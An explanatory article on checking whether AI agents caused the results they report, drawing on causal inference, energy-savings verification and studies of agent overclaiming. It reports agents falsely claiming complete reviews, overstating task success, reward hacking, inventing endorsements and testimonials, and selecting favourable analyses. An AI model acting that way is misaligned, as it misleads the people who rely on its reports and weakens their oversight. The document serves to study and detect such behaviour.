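# How to check whether an AI agent caused the results it reports

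## What an agent asserts when it claims a result

An AI agent is a system, usually a large language model connected to software tools, that takes actions over many steps towards a goal someone has given it. Companies use agents to write code, audit accounts, run operations and cut costs. At the end of the work, the agent normally writes a report on what it did and what resulted. The report often contains an impact claim, a statement that the agent's actions produced a particular result. Testing such a claim takes ordinary auditing and causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would have happened without a given action.

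In an invented example, a company asks an agent to reduce what it pays for cloud computing (servers and storage rented from a supplier). The agent reports that it cut the monthly bill from $500,000 to $400,000, "saving $1.2 million a year". It attributes the cut to deleting idle servers ($40,000 a month), moving storage to a cheaper tier ($25,000) and obtaining a supplier discount ($35,000). These amounts add up to $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, so the arithmetic is correct. But the agent has made five claims, and each can be true while the next is false.

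1. The agent carried out the three actions.
2. The bill fell. It might not have: the agent deletes servers on Monday and an engineering team rents new ones on Tuesday.
3. The measurement is sound. The invoice can show $400,000 only because the supplier has not yet billed the last week of usage.
4. The actions caused the fall. Costs can really drop because a large customer left and took its traffic along.
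5. The amount and the duration are right. The actions may have caused a fall of $60,000, or a fall of $100,000 that ends when the discount expires.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real coding session in which an agent did real work but did not achieve the result it reported. A user's software kept failing because database tables did not exist. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist when other parts of the program accessed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every block of database commands that began with a comment, and all of them did.

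### The bill that never arrives

That user could find the error by restarting a server. A claim about cause is harder to test, since it compares something that happened with something that did not. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out the standard notation. Each unit (a patient, a pupil, here the company's cloud account in a given month) has two potential responses, one with the treatment and one without it. Write Y(1) for the bill with the agent's actions and Y(0) for the bill without them, all else being the same. The causal effect is

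Y(1) − Y(0).

Y(0) is the counterfactual. In the example Y(1) is $400,000, so the saving the agent caused is Y(0) minus $400,000.

The company will receive only the Y(1) invoice for the month. Nobody can observe both responses on the same unit, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His illustration is a light switch. Someone who flicks it and sees the light come on feels sure the light would otherwise have stayed off, usually with good reason, but only because lights tend to stay off until someone touches the switch. If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, the same observation would show very little, and cloud bills often go up and down by themselves too.

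So something has to stand in for Y(0), and the stand-in is the baseline. The agent in the example used the previous month's bill, which amounts to assuming that without it the company would have paid $500,000 again. Other assumptions fit the same two invoices equally well:

| What would have happened without the agent | Y(0) | Saving the agent caused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | $500,000 | $100,000 |
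| The supplier gives every customer the same discount anyway | $465,000 | $65,000 |
| The company's engineers make all three changes that month | $400,000 | $0 |
| Growing traffic pushes the bill up by a tenth | $550,000 | $150,000 |

In the last row, the agent understated its effect. An agent that doesn't name a baseline has still used one, usually the last figure from before it started.

Holland describes two ways of handling the problem. One is to argue that the unit is stable enough for an earlier measurement to serve as Y(0), as scientists might with laboratory equipment they know well. The other is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit, by comparing the average outcome of many units that received the treatment with that of many that didn't. Both rely on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

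Energy engineers faced these problems long before AI agents existed. The Efficiency Valuation Organization's *IPMVP Generally Accepted M&V Principles* (2018) starts from the observation that nobody can measure a saving directly, because a saving is an absence of consumption. Engineers instead compare consumption before and after, and adjust for changed conditions. The protocol recognises savings only for periods in which someone has followed its measurement procedures, so a report that projects future savings from past ones does not comply with it. By that standard, after one month at the lower bill, $1.1 million of the $1.2 million saving the agent claimed is a forecast.

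The terms gross and net come from the same field. For the cloud bill, the gross saving is the whole measured fall, $100,000, and the net saving is the part the agent caused. Violette and Rathbun (2017), in *Estimating Net Savings*, a guide to evaluating energy-efficiency programmes, define the terms a little differently. Their gross figure is the effect of the energy-saving measures, including those people would have installed without the programme, but it excludes unrelated changes in consumption. Their net figure is the effect of the programme that promoted the measures.

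The two differ mostly because of free-riders, participants who would have taken the step without the programme. Violette and Rathbun divide them into total, partial and deferred, and the deferred ones are easy to overlook. If the company's engineers would have deleted the idle servers two months later, the agent's deletion saves only $80,000, but the annual figure includes $480,000 for it. The correction can also go upwards, because of what the guide calls spillover. For example, another team might copy the agent's storage rule in an account the agent never touched, and no report would include that saving.

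### Whether agents help, and whether this one did

A good experiment might show a company that agents of this kind cut cloud bills by some amount on average, but not whether this agent cut this bill. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) treat these as separate questions that need different tools. They open with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The court was willing to consider the general claim only for the highest dose, and it found the specific claim unproven in the two test cases.

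*The Probability of Causation* (2017) has a simpler case. Ann is deciding whether to take an aspirin. In a trial, 30% of people who took it recovered, against 12% of those who did not, so she should take it. If she takes it and recovers, the trial shows only that the probability that aspirin cured her is between 60% and 100%. Of 100 people like Ann, 30 would recover with aspirin and 12 would recover without it. If all 12 are among the 30, then 18 of the 30 recovered because of the drug, or 60%. If none of the 12 are among the 30, all 30 recovered because of the drug (aspirin would have to stop the 12 from recovering, which is odd but consistent with the numbers). A bigger trial of the same kind would not narrow the range. As Dawid and Musio explain, nobody sees both outcomes in one person, so no data show directly how the two groups overlap.

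They add that knowing the mechanism can narrow the range. The mechanism is easier to see in cloud billing than in medicine, because an itemised invoice lists each server and a deleted server drops off the list. It is still uncertain whether somebody else would have deleted the server if the agent hadn't.

Which question matters depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to keep using agents needs to know their average effect. If it pays a vendor a share of "savings achieved", it needs to know whether the agent caused this particular saving. Anyone who takes the agent's claim literally also needs to know this, because the agent wrote that *it* cut the bill.

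The transcript, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, shows the order of events but does not by itself show whether an action caused the result. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) built a toy decision problem with two branches. The last action determines the reward on one branch, while a coin toss determines it on the other, whatever the last action is. Both branches can end with an action followed by a reward, and none of the prominent methods for assigning credit that they examined got the whole problem right. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, proves that an action that helps on average and one that harms on average can leave identical records of text, actions and outcomes if an unrecorded circumstance affects both when the agent acts and what would have happened otherwise.

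### The but-for test and where it breaks

Courts still have to decide single cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, they usually use the but-for test: would the victim have suffered the harm without the defendant's action? For the agent, the question is whether the bill would have fallen without its actions. This is the comparison of Y(1) with Y(0) in words. The test works most of the time, but it fails in two kinds of case.

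In one kind of case, two causes operate at once and either would have been enough. Two fires merge and burn down a house, for example. The house would still have burned without either one of them, so by the counterfactual test neither fire caused the loss. The same problem arises if a test environment costs $10,000 a month and the agent's shutdown order takes effect at midnight on the first, just as the environment reaches an expiry date that an engineer set in the spring. David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, thought such cases too unclear to test a theory on, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). Judges have been less hesitant, and refuse to conclude that neither fire caused the loss.

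In the other kind, one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. The first fire destroys the house shortly before the second arrives. Similarly, an agent might delete idle servers on the 3rd of the month that the company's automatic clean-up would have deleted on the 10th. Without the agent, the servers would still have been gone by the end of the month, so by this test the agent did not cause the deletion, even though it carried it out.

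Lawyers have fixed the test in several ways. One fix counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. Both merging fires then count as causes, and so do the shutdown order and the expiry date. Another counts an act as a cause if it made the result happen earlier than it otherwise would have.

The first repair can double-count savings. If the agent and the engineer each caused the shutdown and each reports the full saving, the company records $20,000 saved on an environment that cost $10,000. The credit then has to be divided, for instance with the Shapley value, which gives each contributor the value it adds, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join. The question about timing gives a dollar amount directly, because the agent brought the deletion forward by seven days and its net saving is therefore seven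 days of server charges. A manager should get different answers when asking who deleted the servers and what the agent was worth.

No repair to the test settles what should replace the agent's action when it is taken away. Holland insists that an effect is always relative to some alternative, and Zhang makes the same point about agents, noting that a different comparison action defines a different quantity. "Without the agent" might mean that nobody looked at the bill, or that an engineer kept reviewing it and would have caught the idle servers but nothing else. All else equal, the agent saved $100,000 a month compared with the first alternative and $60,000 compared with the second. Both figures are correct, so anyone who claims an impact has to name the alternative.

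### Mistakes, overclaims and reward hacking

Sometimes a false impact claim is an honest mistake about cause. The agent made its changes, the bill fell, and the agent reasonably credited its own work because every record it could reach supported that explanation. But a supplier's unannounced billing change had also lowered the bill.

An overclaim is a statement in a report that goes beyond what the records support, whatever the intent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) count only statements contradicted by evidence the agent already had, such as a claim to have read a file it never opened. Yang and colleagues also count claims whose scope or certainty exceeds the evidence, and they note that an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled.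 Suppose an agent writes that it obtained a discount, but the transcript shows only an email asking for one. That is an overclaim even if the supplier has already approved the discount without the agent knowing.

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model that simulated software environments learned to insert assurances of success into its predicted tool outputs. Its scores from an automated judge rose without the predictions becoming more accurate. In the cloud example, an agent scored on one account's bill could move servers to another department's account and report the move accurately, but the company would have saved nothing.

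Checking an agent's claim doesn't require a finding about intent. Smyth and colleagues designed their criterion to work without one, by comparing the final response with the recorded tool calls. Comparing a claimed saving with an invoice or a baseline also gives the same result whether the agent was careless, misinformed or deceptive. Intent may matter later, when someone decides whether to retrain or withdraw the agent. Requiring proof of intent first would leave many bad figures uncorrected, because an invoice is much easier to get than evidence of intent.

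### The order of the checks

The checker first writes down the claim, specifying which actions, bill and months it covers and what the result is compared with. The next step is to confirm that the work was done, meaning that the servers are gone, the storage is in the cheaper tier and the supplier has signed the discount. EVO puts this kind of check ahead of other verification of savings and describes it as a low-cost initial step. If nobody signed the discount, there is no point in investigating its $35,000 further. The checker then tests the measurement and estimates the counterfactual, by experiment where the company can run one and by statistical comparison where it cannot. Only then is there a net figure to divide among the agent, the engineers and anyone else with a share in it. The last step is to decide who should do the checking, which depends on how much money is at stake and who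 gains from a large number.

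## How often agents' reports go beyond what they did

Any given agent report is quite likely to contain an overclaim. In everyday coding work, a little over a third of reports contain at least one statement that the agent's own records don't support. In long file reviews, more than half of reports mislead the reader about how much the agent read. Severe cases are much rarer, occurring in around 2% of coding sessions. Nearly all of these figures concern claims to have finished something, and researchers have far less data on how often agents wrongly claim to have caused something.

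### Reviews of unopened files

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure one kind of overclaim. It has five review tasks: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, checking an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers broke no tools and withheld no files, and all the files for a task fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompt also asked agents to report how they had scoped their review, so they could always answer honestly.

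To decide whether an agent had read a file, the researchers listed the lines that appeared only in that file. The file counted as "touched" if any of them appeared in the output of a tool the agent used. A keyword search that returned one such line from a long file was enough, and so was a read by a subagent (a second agent that does part of the first agent's work). A file name in a directory listing was not enough. A program identified the touched files from the transcript, and a language model then compared the agent's final response with the list of untouched files.

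Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of those runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, in 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted the gap. So 80.4% of the incomplete reviews misled the reader, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Across all runs, 55% ended in a misleading report. The test also missed a good deal of skimming. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines, but none of these runs could count as an overclaim.

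The researchers planted between one and four defects in each task. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Unread evidence accounts for most of the difference, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read and only 1.8% of the others. The false claim itself didn't cause the misses. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most defects, 76.8%, but their users knew that someone still had to check the rest.

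Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding on purpose, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be applied to every job. They are a better guide to work that is long, dull and easy to describe as finished, such as going through a year of cloud invoices.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues studied ordinary work instead. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one complete report from each session that had one. After removing reports that were out of scope or unclear, they had 435. One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the result. They did not judge a claim unfaithful solely because there was no test.

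Of the 162 reports that failed (37.24% of the total), 62 contained one unfaithful claim and 100 contained two or more, so a checker who finds one error has good reason to look for another.

To classify the errors, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted or corrected. They sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
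|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after pushing the finished changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when the folder held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without having isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a new fix as live, citing a health check of the older version |

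The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong in two categories. The shares may also be different for errors that nobody spotted. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users how agents fail them. The failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

Few of these errors involve invented work. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository had really merged the changes, and 225 tests had passed. Signs of effort in a transcript are therefore weak evidence that the final summary is right.

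Two larger studies of real sessions give very different figures because they count different things. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back against the agent. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. That is a share of complaints, not of sessions, and it leaves out every false report that the developer believed. The share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, even as complaints overall became rarer. Part of the rise may have occurred because command-line sessions became more common later in the period. Misreporting makes up a larger share of complaints about command-line agents than about agents inside code editors, and the rise was not statistically significant within either group alone.

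*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the AI research organisation Transluce, found severe overselling in 1.8% of 8,600 sessions, many of them also from SWE-chat. To count as severe, an overclaim had to be flagrant, such as an invented test result, or have serious consequences, such as untested code going live. A wrong count of to-do items makes a report unfaithful by Yang and colleagues' standard but is far too minor to count as severe here. A checker can reasonably expect some error in one report out of three and a severe overclaim far less often.

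Yang and colleagues also used their four categories to build FaithDetector, which runs on the model GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in a report and compares each with the records from before the report. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, they compared it with the same model simply asked to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the simple request, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful, compared with 79%. Some of its false alarms occurred because it was too strict. In one case, it rejected a statement that an installation command had generated a file because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards, even though that command normally generates it.

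### The fix that fixed nothing

Yang and colleagues describe an agent that made a real edit but reported a false result. The agent wrote that its change "ensures tables exist", and anyone who opened the edited files would have found the new code. But that code discarded the commands that should have created the missing database tables, and the agent reread it only after the user objected.

"Ensures" is a causal claim, but the agent had observed only its own edit and inferred the effect. The tables were still missing after the edit, as they would have been without it, so the edit had no effect on them. Yang and colleagues found that in 56 of the 339 claims, an agent made the same inference, treating an edit or a partial check as proof that something worked. In another session, a rebuilt plugin passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds against a mock version of the program it belonged to. The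 agent assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

Among documented errors, this pattern is the closest to a false impact claim, but it is much easier to catch. The promised result never happened, so checking the end state (the system's condition after the agent stops) exposes the error. In the hypothetical cloud example, by contrast, the bill does fall, so a checker can confirm every deleted server and every dollar on the invoice and still not know whether the agent lowered the bill.

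### How a refusal became an endorsement

When several agents work together, a false claim can grow as it passes between them. Shoshannah Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents with their own computers and a shared group chat pursue open-ended goals. Told to reduce global poverty, one agent built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and several agents running on Claude models (since superseded) emailed charities to promote it. One charity, Heifer International, replied, sending separate refusals to two of the agents.

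The agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal from the charity Heifer showed that Heifer had read and reviewed the tool. It told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, which gave them "social proof". Over dozens of emails, this grew into claims that Heifer found the tool valuable, that its senior director had tested it, that Heifer had adopted it, and finally that Heifer was "deploying globally". One email credited Heifer with a test of loading speeds that another agent had carried out.

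The agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 had also received a refusal and at first understood it correctly. Its notes contained both the refusal and the "social proof" claim, and it went on to send some of the most exaggerated emails. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning. The agents later exaggerated without a false rumour to prompt them, while promoting a puzzle game. Most began with accurate emails but were inventing users and testimonials after five or ten.

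These were promotional emails, not reports to an employer, and Tekofsky collected examples instead of measuring a rate. But the same thing could easily happen inside a company if one agent wrote that a supplier was "considering" a discount, a second wrote that the supplier had agreed, and a third added $35,000 to the reported monthly saving. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also said in 2025 that Claude had presented publicly available information as discoveries.

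### Conclusions from invalid data

An agent can also do all the work it reports and still draw a conclusion that the data can't support. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 97 tasks based on Lean Six Sigma, a method for improving industrial processes that requires certain checks before certain conclusions. For example, an engineer has to show that a measuring gauge gives repeatable readings before using it to analyse variation in a product. Each task had versions in which a check passed and versions in which the same check failed.

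Across 13 models, agents made the right choice in 92% of the matched decisions where the check had passed, but in only 19% of those where it had failed. In 174 of the errors, the agent ran an analysis even though it had already correctly computed the failing check that ruled it out.

The 19% figure is harsh because the scorer penalised any forbidden calculation, even one the agent left out of its report. So certified experts read a sample of the reports from 11 of the models. They estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the decisions where the agent should have stopped or changed course (interval 31% to 61%). In the cloud example, the equivalent would be an agent that notices the invoice lacks a week of usage but still uses it to calculate the annual saving.

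### Why agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of success. Models are trained partly to produce what a grader rates highly, and a grader who sees only the final report can't tell a finished job from a well-described unfinished one. A report that admits a gap may even score lower. On hard or tedious tasks, doing the work also takes much more effort than claiming to have done it. The problem could arise even with accurate grading if the training tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported, because nothing in training would have taught them the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it.

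Smyth and colleagues did not test either version. The most direct evidence they cite comes from OpenAI, which blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. That suggests the remedy was too narrow, but it doesn't refute the explanation, because the rest of their training may have continued to reward apparent success.

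Peng and colleagues tested a related idea, that agents keep working because their instructions seem to require a finished product. They told agents that a justified stop counted as completion and that invalid work would get no credit. In cases where agents should have stopped or changed course, GPT-6 Astra went from 23% to 79% correct, but DeepSeek-v4-pro stayed at 23%, and 12 of the 13 models remained below 50%. In cases where it should have continued, GPT-6 Astra fell from 82% to 67% correct. Pressure from the instructions is therefore at most part of the cause. The experiment can't rule out habits from training, which one paragraph in a prompt may not undo.

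Agents might also misreport their work because they forget details. An agent that runs for days has to compress its older records into notes, which leave some details out. Tekofsky suspects that this happened to o3, which made up placeholder data, such as a name and password for an account, and later treated it as real. But forgetting doesn't explain the Opus 4.1 agent, whose notes still contained the refusal, or the overclaiming in OverclaimBench, where all the files fitted into the models' context. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of all their episodes to lost context, though the true share might be higher because they couldn't determine the cause of about half of the misreporting episodes.

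The last explanation is that agents pass on claims they haven't checked. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, that the model can do this with its subagents' claims. They ran a further 1,200 reviews in which they either required or prohibited subagents. Agents touched every file more often when they used subagents. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this rate was higher with subagents than without. For the GPT models, it was at or near 100% either way, so unchecked claims from subagents can't fully explain the misleading reports.

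In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain of six agents, each completing a step and reporting on it. He planted a defect at one of the first five steps and asked an auditor model to identify which one. In one set of runs, where none of the agents had suggested the right step, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% of the time from the underlying documents. Random guessing would have found it 20% of the time. When Arslan deleted each agent's suspicion about the defect's origin from its report, accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. When the suspicion was correct, deleting it lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. Wrong suspicions also misled stronger auditor models, though somewhat less. A person checking the cloud saving can avoid this problem by reading the invoices before the agent's explanation of them. Asking the agent to recheck its own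 work is a weaker safeguard, because models tend to judge their own work leniently (*Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026).

### False claims about cause

OverclaimBench and the studies of coding sessions mostly measure how often agents falsely claim to have completed work, not how often they falsely claim to have caused a result. These rates still matter for impact claims, because an agent that claims its work had an effect is usually also claiming that it did the work. Published measurements of how often agents describe their work accurately but are wrong about what caused the result are hard to find.

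Yang and colleagues counted a similar error, a subtype of faulty explanation in which an agent presents a cause as established when the evidence doesn't isolate it. They found it in 25 of their 339 claims (7.4%). With the silent audio player, for example, the agent blamed one component, and a later version that bypassed the wider chain of components worked. That shows the fault was somewhere in the bypassed chain, but not which component caused it. The agent was reasoning from a fault back to its cause, while most impact claims go from the agent's action to a good result.

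In InnovationEval, an evaluation summarised in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), research agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Such selection can produce an apparent gain without any improvement in the method. If 20 runs vary randomly around the same average, the best will typically be almost two standard deviations above it. The agents' scores were real, but their methods had caused little of the claimed improvement. Most of it disappeared once the evaluators removed the selection that the task didn't allow.

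Agents can also draw the wrong lessons from luck in their own past work. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models a choice between two interchangeable tools and a log that showed which one was more reliable. In a scripted earlier run, one of the tools had succeeded or failed, an outcome the experimenter assigned. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the log before choosing a tool. When the better tool had failed by chance, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. The effect was concentrated in six of the 11 models.

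The opposite case, where a poor choice happens to succeed and the agent credits the choice, matters more for impact claims. Nakayashiki found that the lessons had no measurable effect in that case. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment measured which tool a model picked next when given the full log, not how it would have reported the success to an employer.

There is little evidence on how agents divide credit, and not all of it shows self-promotion. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), humans and language-model agents made risky decisions in pairs and then rated their own responsibility for the outcome. The agents were less inclined than the humans to take more credit for successes than blame for failures, and they chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) reports that models, like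 people, explain a failure differently depending on whether they are cast as the actor or as an observer.

*XYEval* (2026) found that when users included a misleading suggestion in a request, agents often adopted it and presented it as their own hypothesis, and first-person phrases such as "I think" more than doubled. If an engineer suggests deleting idle servers and the agent deletes them, the report may well describe the idea as the agent's, and only the original request will show that the engineer suggested it.

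## Writing claims and comparisons down before the agent acts

An agent that tries many things and reports the ones that seemed to work will look effective even if none of them did anything. Suppose an agent makes 20 useless changes to a cloud account, and someone checks each one with a test that wrongly passes a useless change 5% of the time. Each change has a 95% chance of failing the test, as it should. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one change appears to succeed is

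1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Every sentence in the resulting report can be true. The reader just never hears about the other changes.

The remedy is to write down the claim and the comparison before the agent acts. J-PAL's *Pre-analysis plans* explains two ways that people who evaluate social programmes do this. They pre-register a study by entering it in a registry before the programme begins, and they write a pre-analysis plan that describes how they will analyse the data. A company that uses agents needs a simple version of both, a dated claim and an agreed calculation.

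### Choosing after the results are in

Picking the start date or the metric after seeing the results has the same effect as picking the winning action. In the invented cloud example, suppose the six bills before the agent started were $430,000, $440,000, $450,000, $440,000, $440,000 and $500,000. The new bill of $400,000 is a saving of $100,000 compared with the last of these, but $50,000 compared with their average. The agent could also report the total bill, the bill per customer, per request or for servers alone. Five start dates and four metrics make 20 comparisons. These comparisons overlap, so the chance of a false success is probably below 64%, but it is well above 5%.

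Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how strongly agents select analyses by their results. They simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, in which the programme had no effect on any outcome, and asked four frontier agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". A statistically significant effect should appear at most 5% of the time in such data, but the agents reported one in 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 98% (GPT-6-Luna) of the datasets. The individual analyses were mostly sound. Code that GPT-6-Luna had written in a companion experiment gave false positives only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time on fresh data with no effect. The excess false positives came from choosing an analysis after seeing its result. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this wasn't enough, because the data had also influenced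 which tests they ran.

A reviewer can't see this kind of selection in the finished report, because a sensible analysis looks the same whether it was the first attempt or the hundredth. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent fit 100 statistical models and report one. Agents that started with opposite opinions tended to reach opposite conclusions from the same data, yet an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and most human experts agreed in 78% of a smaller sample. Gunsilius and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of the opinions in newer models, but that doesn't make selection easier to detect. Each agent's analysis cost about $1.68, so expense no longer limits the search much.

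Users may also push an agent to search for favourable results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that users at Meta asked an agent whether any seven-day period showed a significant result. In some sessions, the agent itself recommended removing days with unfavourable readings. Meta now audits sessions for such searches. It allows people to search the data freely when debugging, but a decision to launch a product should rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment.

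Agents don't always select favourable results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents started with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Seven of 11 people had expected the paper to find cherry-picking or similar tricks. However, a company can't tell from a report whether the agent that wrote it selected its results.

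Correcting for selection afterwards is possible, but it takes many reruns and can miss more real effects than a test fixed in advance. Gunsilius and colleagues reran each agent hundreds of times on random parts of the data to measure how much more often it chose the same analysis when the result looked good. Their correction brought the false-positive rate down to 5.1%. When they gave the programme a real effect, raising employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected it 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test fixed in advance. The fixed test had the advantage of measuring the right outcome from the start, but a company that hires an agent to cut its cloud bill also knows which outcome to measure.

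### What to fix in advance

The claim should state exactly which outcome will be measured and where the data will come from. Arnold Ventures' *Pre-Analysis Plan Guidance* (2025), written for researchers who evaluate policies, calls for exact definitions, such as recidivism measured as the number of arrests. "Cloud costs" is too vague, but the outcome could be the total on the supplier's final invoice, before tax and one-off credits. The data should come from a system that the agent can't edit.

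The plan needs a start date, an end date and a list of accounts. The list should include accounts the agent isn't supposed to touch, since costs can move to them.

**The baseline and its adjustments.** Energy engineers make routine adjustments for things that predictably change consumption, such as the weather. EVO defines non-routine adjustments as those for changes in factors that normally stay fixed. Engineers using UT Austin's planning form, *M&V Process and Plan Requirements*, list each variable, its data source, the calculation and the person who will collect the data. The form's example for outdoor temperature specifies the weather station.

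Traffic is the obvious counterpart for a cloud bill. Suppose the company and the agent's vendor agree beforehand that a 10% fall in traffic lowers the bill by 5%. If traffic then falls by 10%, the baseline drops from $500,000 to $475,000 and the saving from $100,000 to $75,000. After the event, the vendor would have every reason to argue for a smaller adjustment. (An agreed baseline can still be wrong, which calls for a separate check.)

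Arnold Ventures wants researchers to state the smallest effect they could detect in practical terms, such as $350 in earnings. A company should also decide what saving would justify keeping the agent. If that is $10,000 a month and the monthly bill normally varies by $20,000, one invoice can't show whether the agent saved that much, and the company will need data from more months or more accounts.

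The value claimed for an agent's work should be what remains after subtracting the costs. Martinez, in *Identifying and Documenting Audit Accomplishments*, gives the example of an agency that recovers $45,000 in improper payments and spends $5,000 collecting them. The auditors who found the payments can claim $40,000. For an agent, the costs include running it, the time people spend reviewing its work, and damage elsewhere, such as a slower website or an engineer's day spent rebuilding a deleted server. Yang and colleagues found that handling a false claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. That figure leaves out the time users spent reading and thinking, so the total time lost is greater. The plan should also name the measures of damage, because few people look for harm after a good result.

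*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adds the agent itself to the list. Its template records the model version, the date of access and the full prompts, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. A saving in April may be weak evidence about the agent the company is running in June, but these records at least make the change visible.

All of this has to happen before there are results. *M&V Guidelines* (Rockwell, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists seven steps for US federal contracts in which a contractor guarantees energy savings. Defining the baseline is the first step and writing the measurement plan is the fourth, before the contractor installs the equipment in the fifth. Under Innovation Growth Lab's *Statistical Analysis Plan Template* (2026), researchers review the measures with the people delivering the programme, then register the plan before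 collecting outcome data. According to BITSS's *Promise and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, early agreement is especially useful when a partner or funder has a stake in the outcome. A vendor that takes a share of the savings has such a stake.

### When the plan has to change

The obvious objection is that operations change too fast for a fixed plan. A company launches a product, a supplier changes its prices, or the agent finds a saving nobody thought of. A team that still follows a plan written in March could be measuring the wrong thing by May.

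Dated amendments deal with much of this, because a reader can see what changed and whether the change came before the results it affected. *Externalise the Memory* (2026), a study of where an AI agent controlling a body should store its experience, went through at least 16 numbered amendments. One dealt with a test environment that reset itself after 24 seconds without the controlling software detecting it. Before starting the runs that the amendment covered, the researchers registered an additional success rate that counted only successes before the reset. Another labelled one analysis as exploratory, and a third corrected the units.

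An amendment written after the results is weaker than one written before them, but better than a silent change. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) discloses two departures from its plan: some parts of the study had fewer trials than planned, and one hypothesis was given a new statistic after the data showed an unexpected reversal. The plan's timestamp came from the project's own code repository, which the paper describes as weaker than registration with an outside body. This weakness would be worse in a company where the agent can write to the repository, so someone other than the agent should hold the plan.

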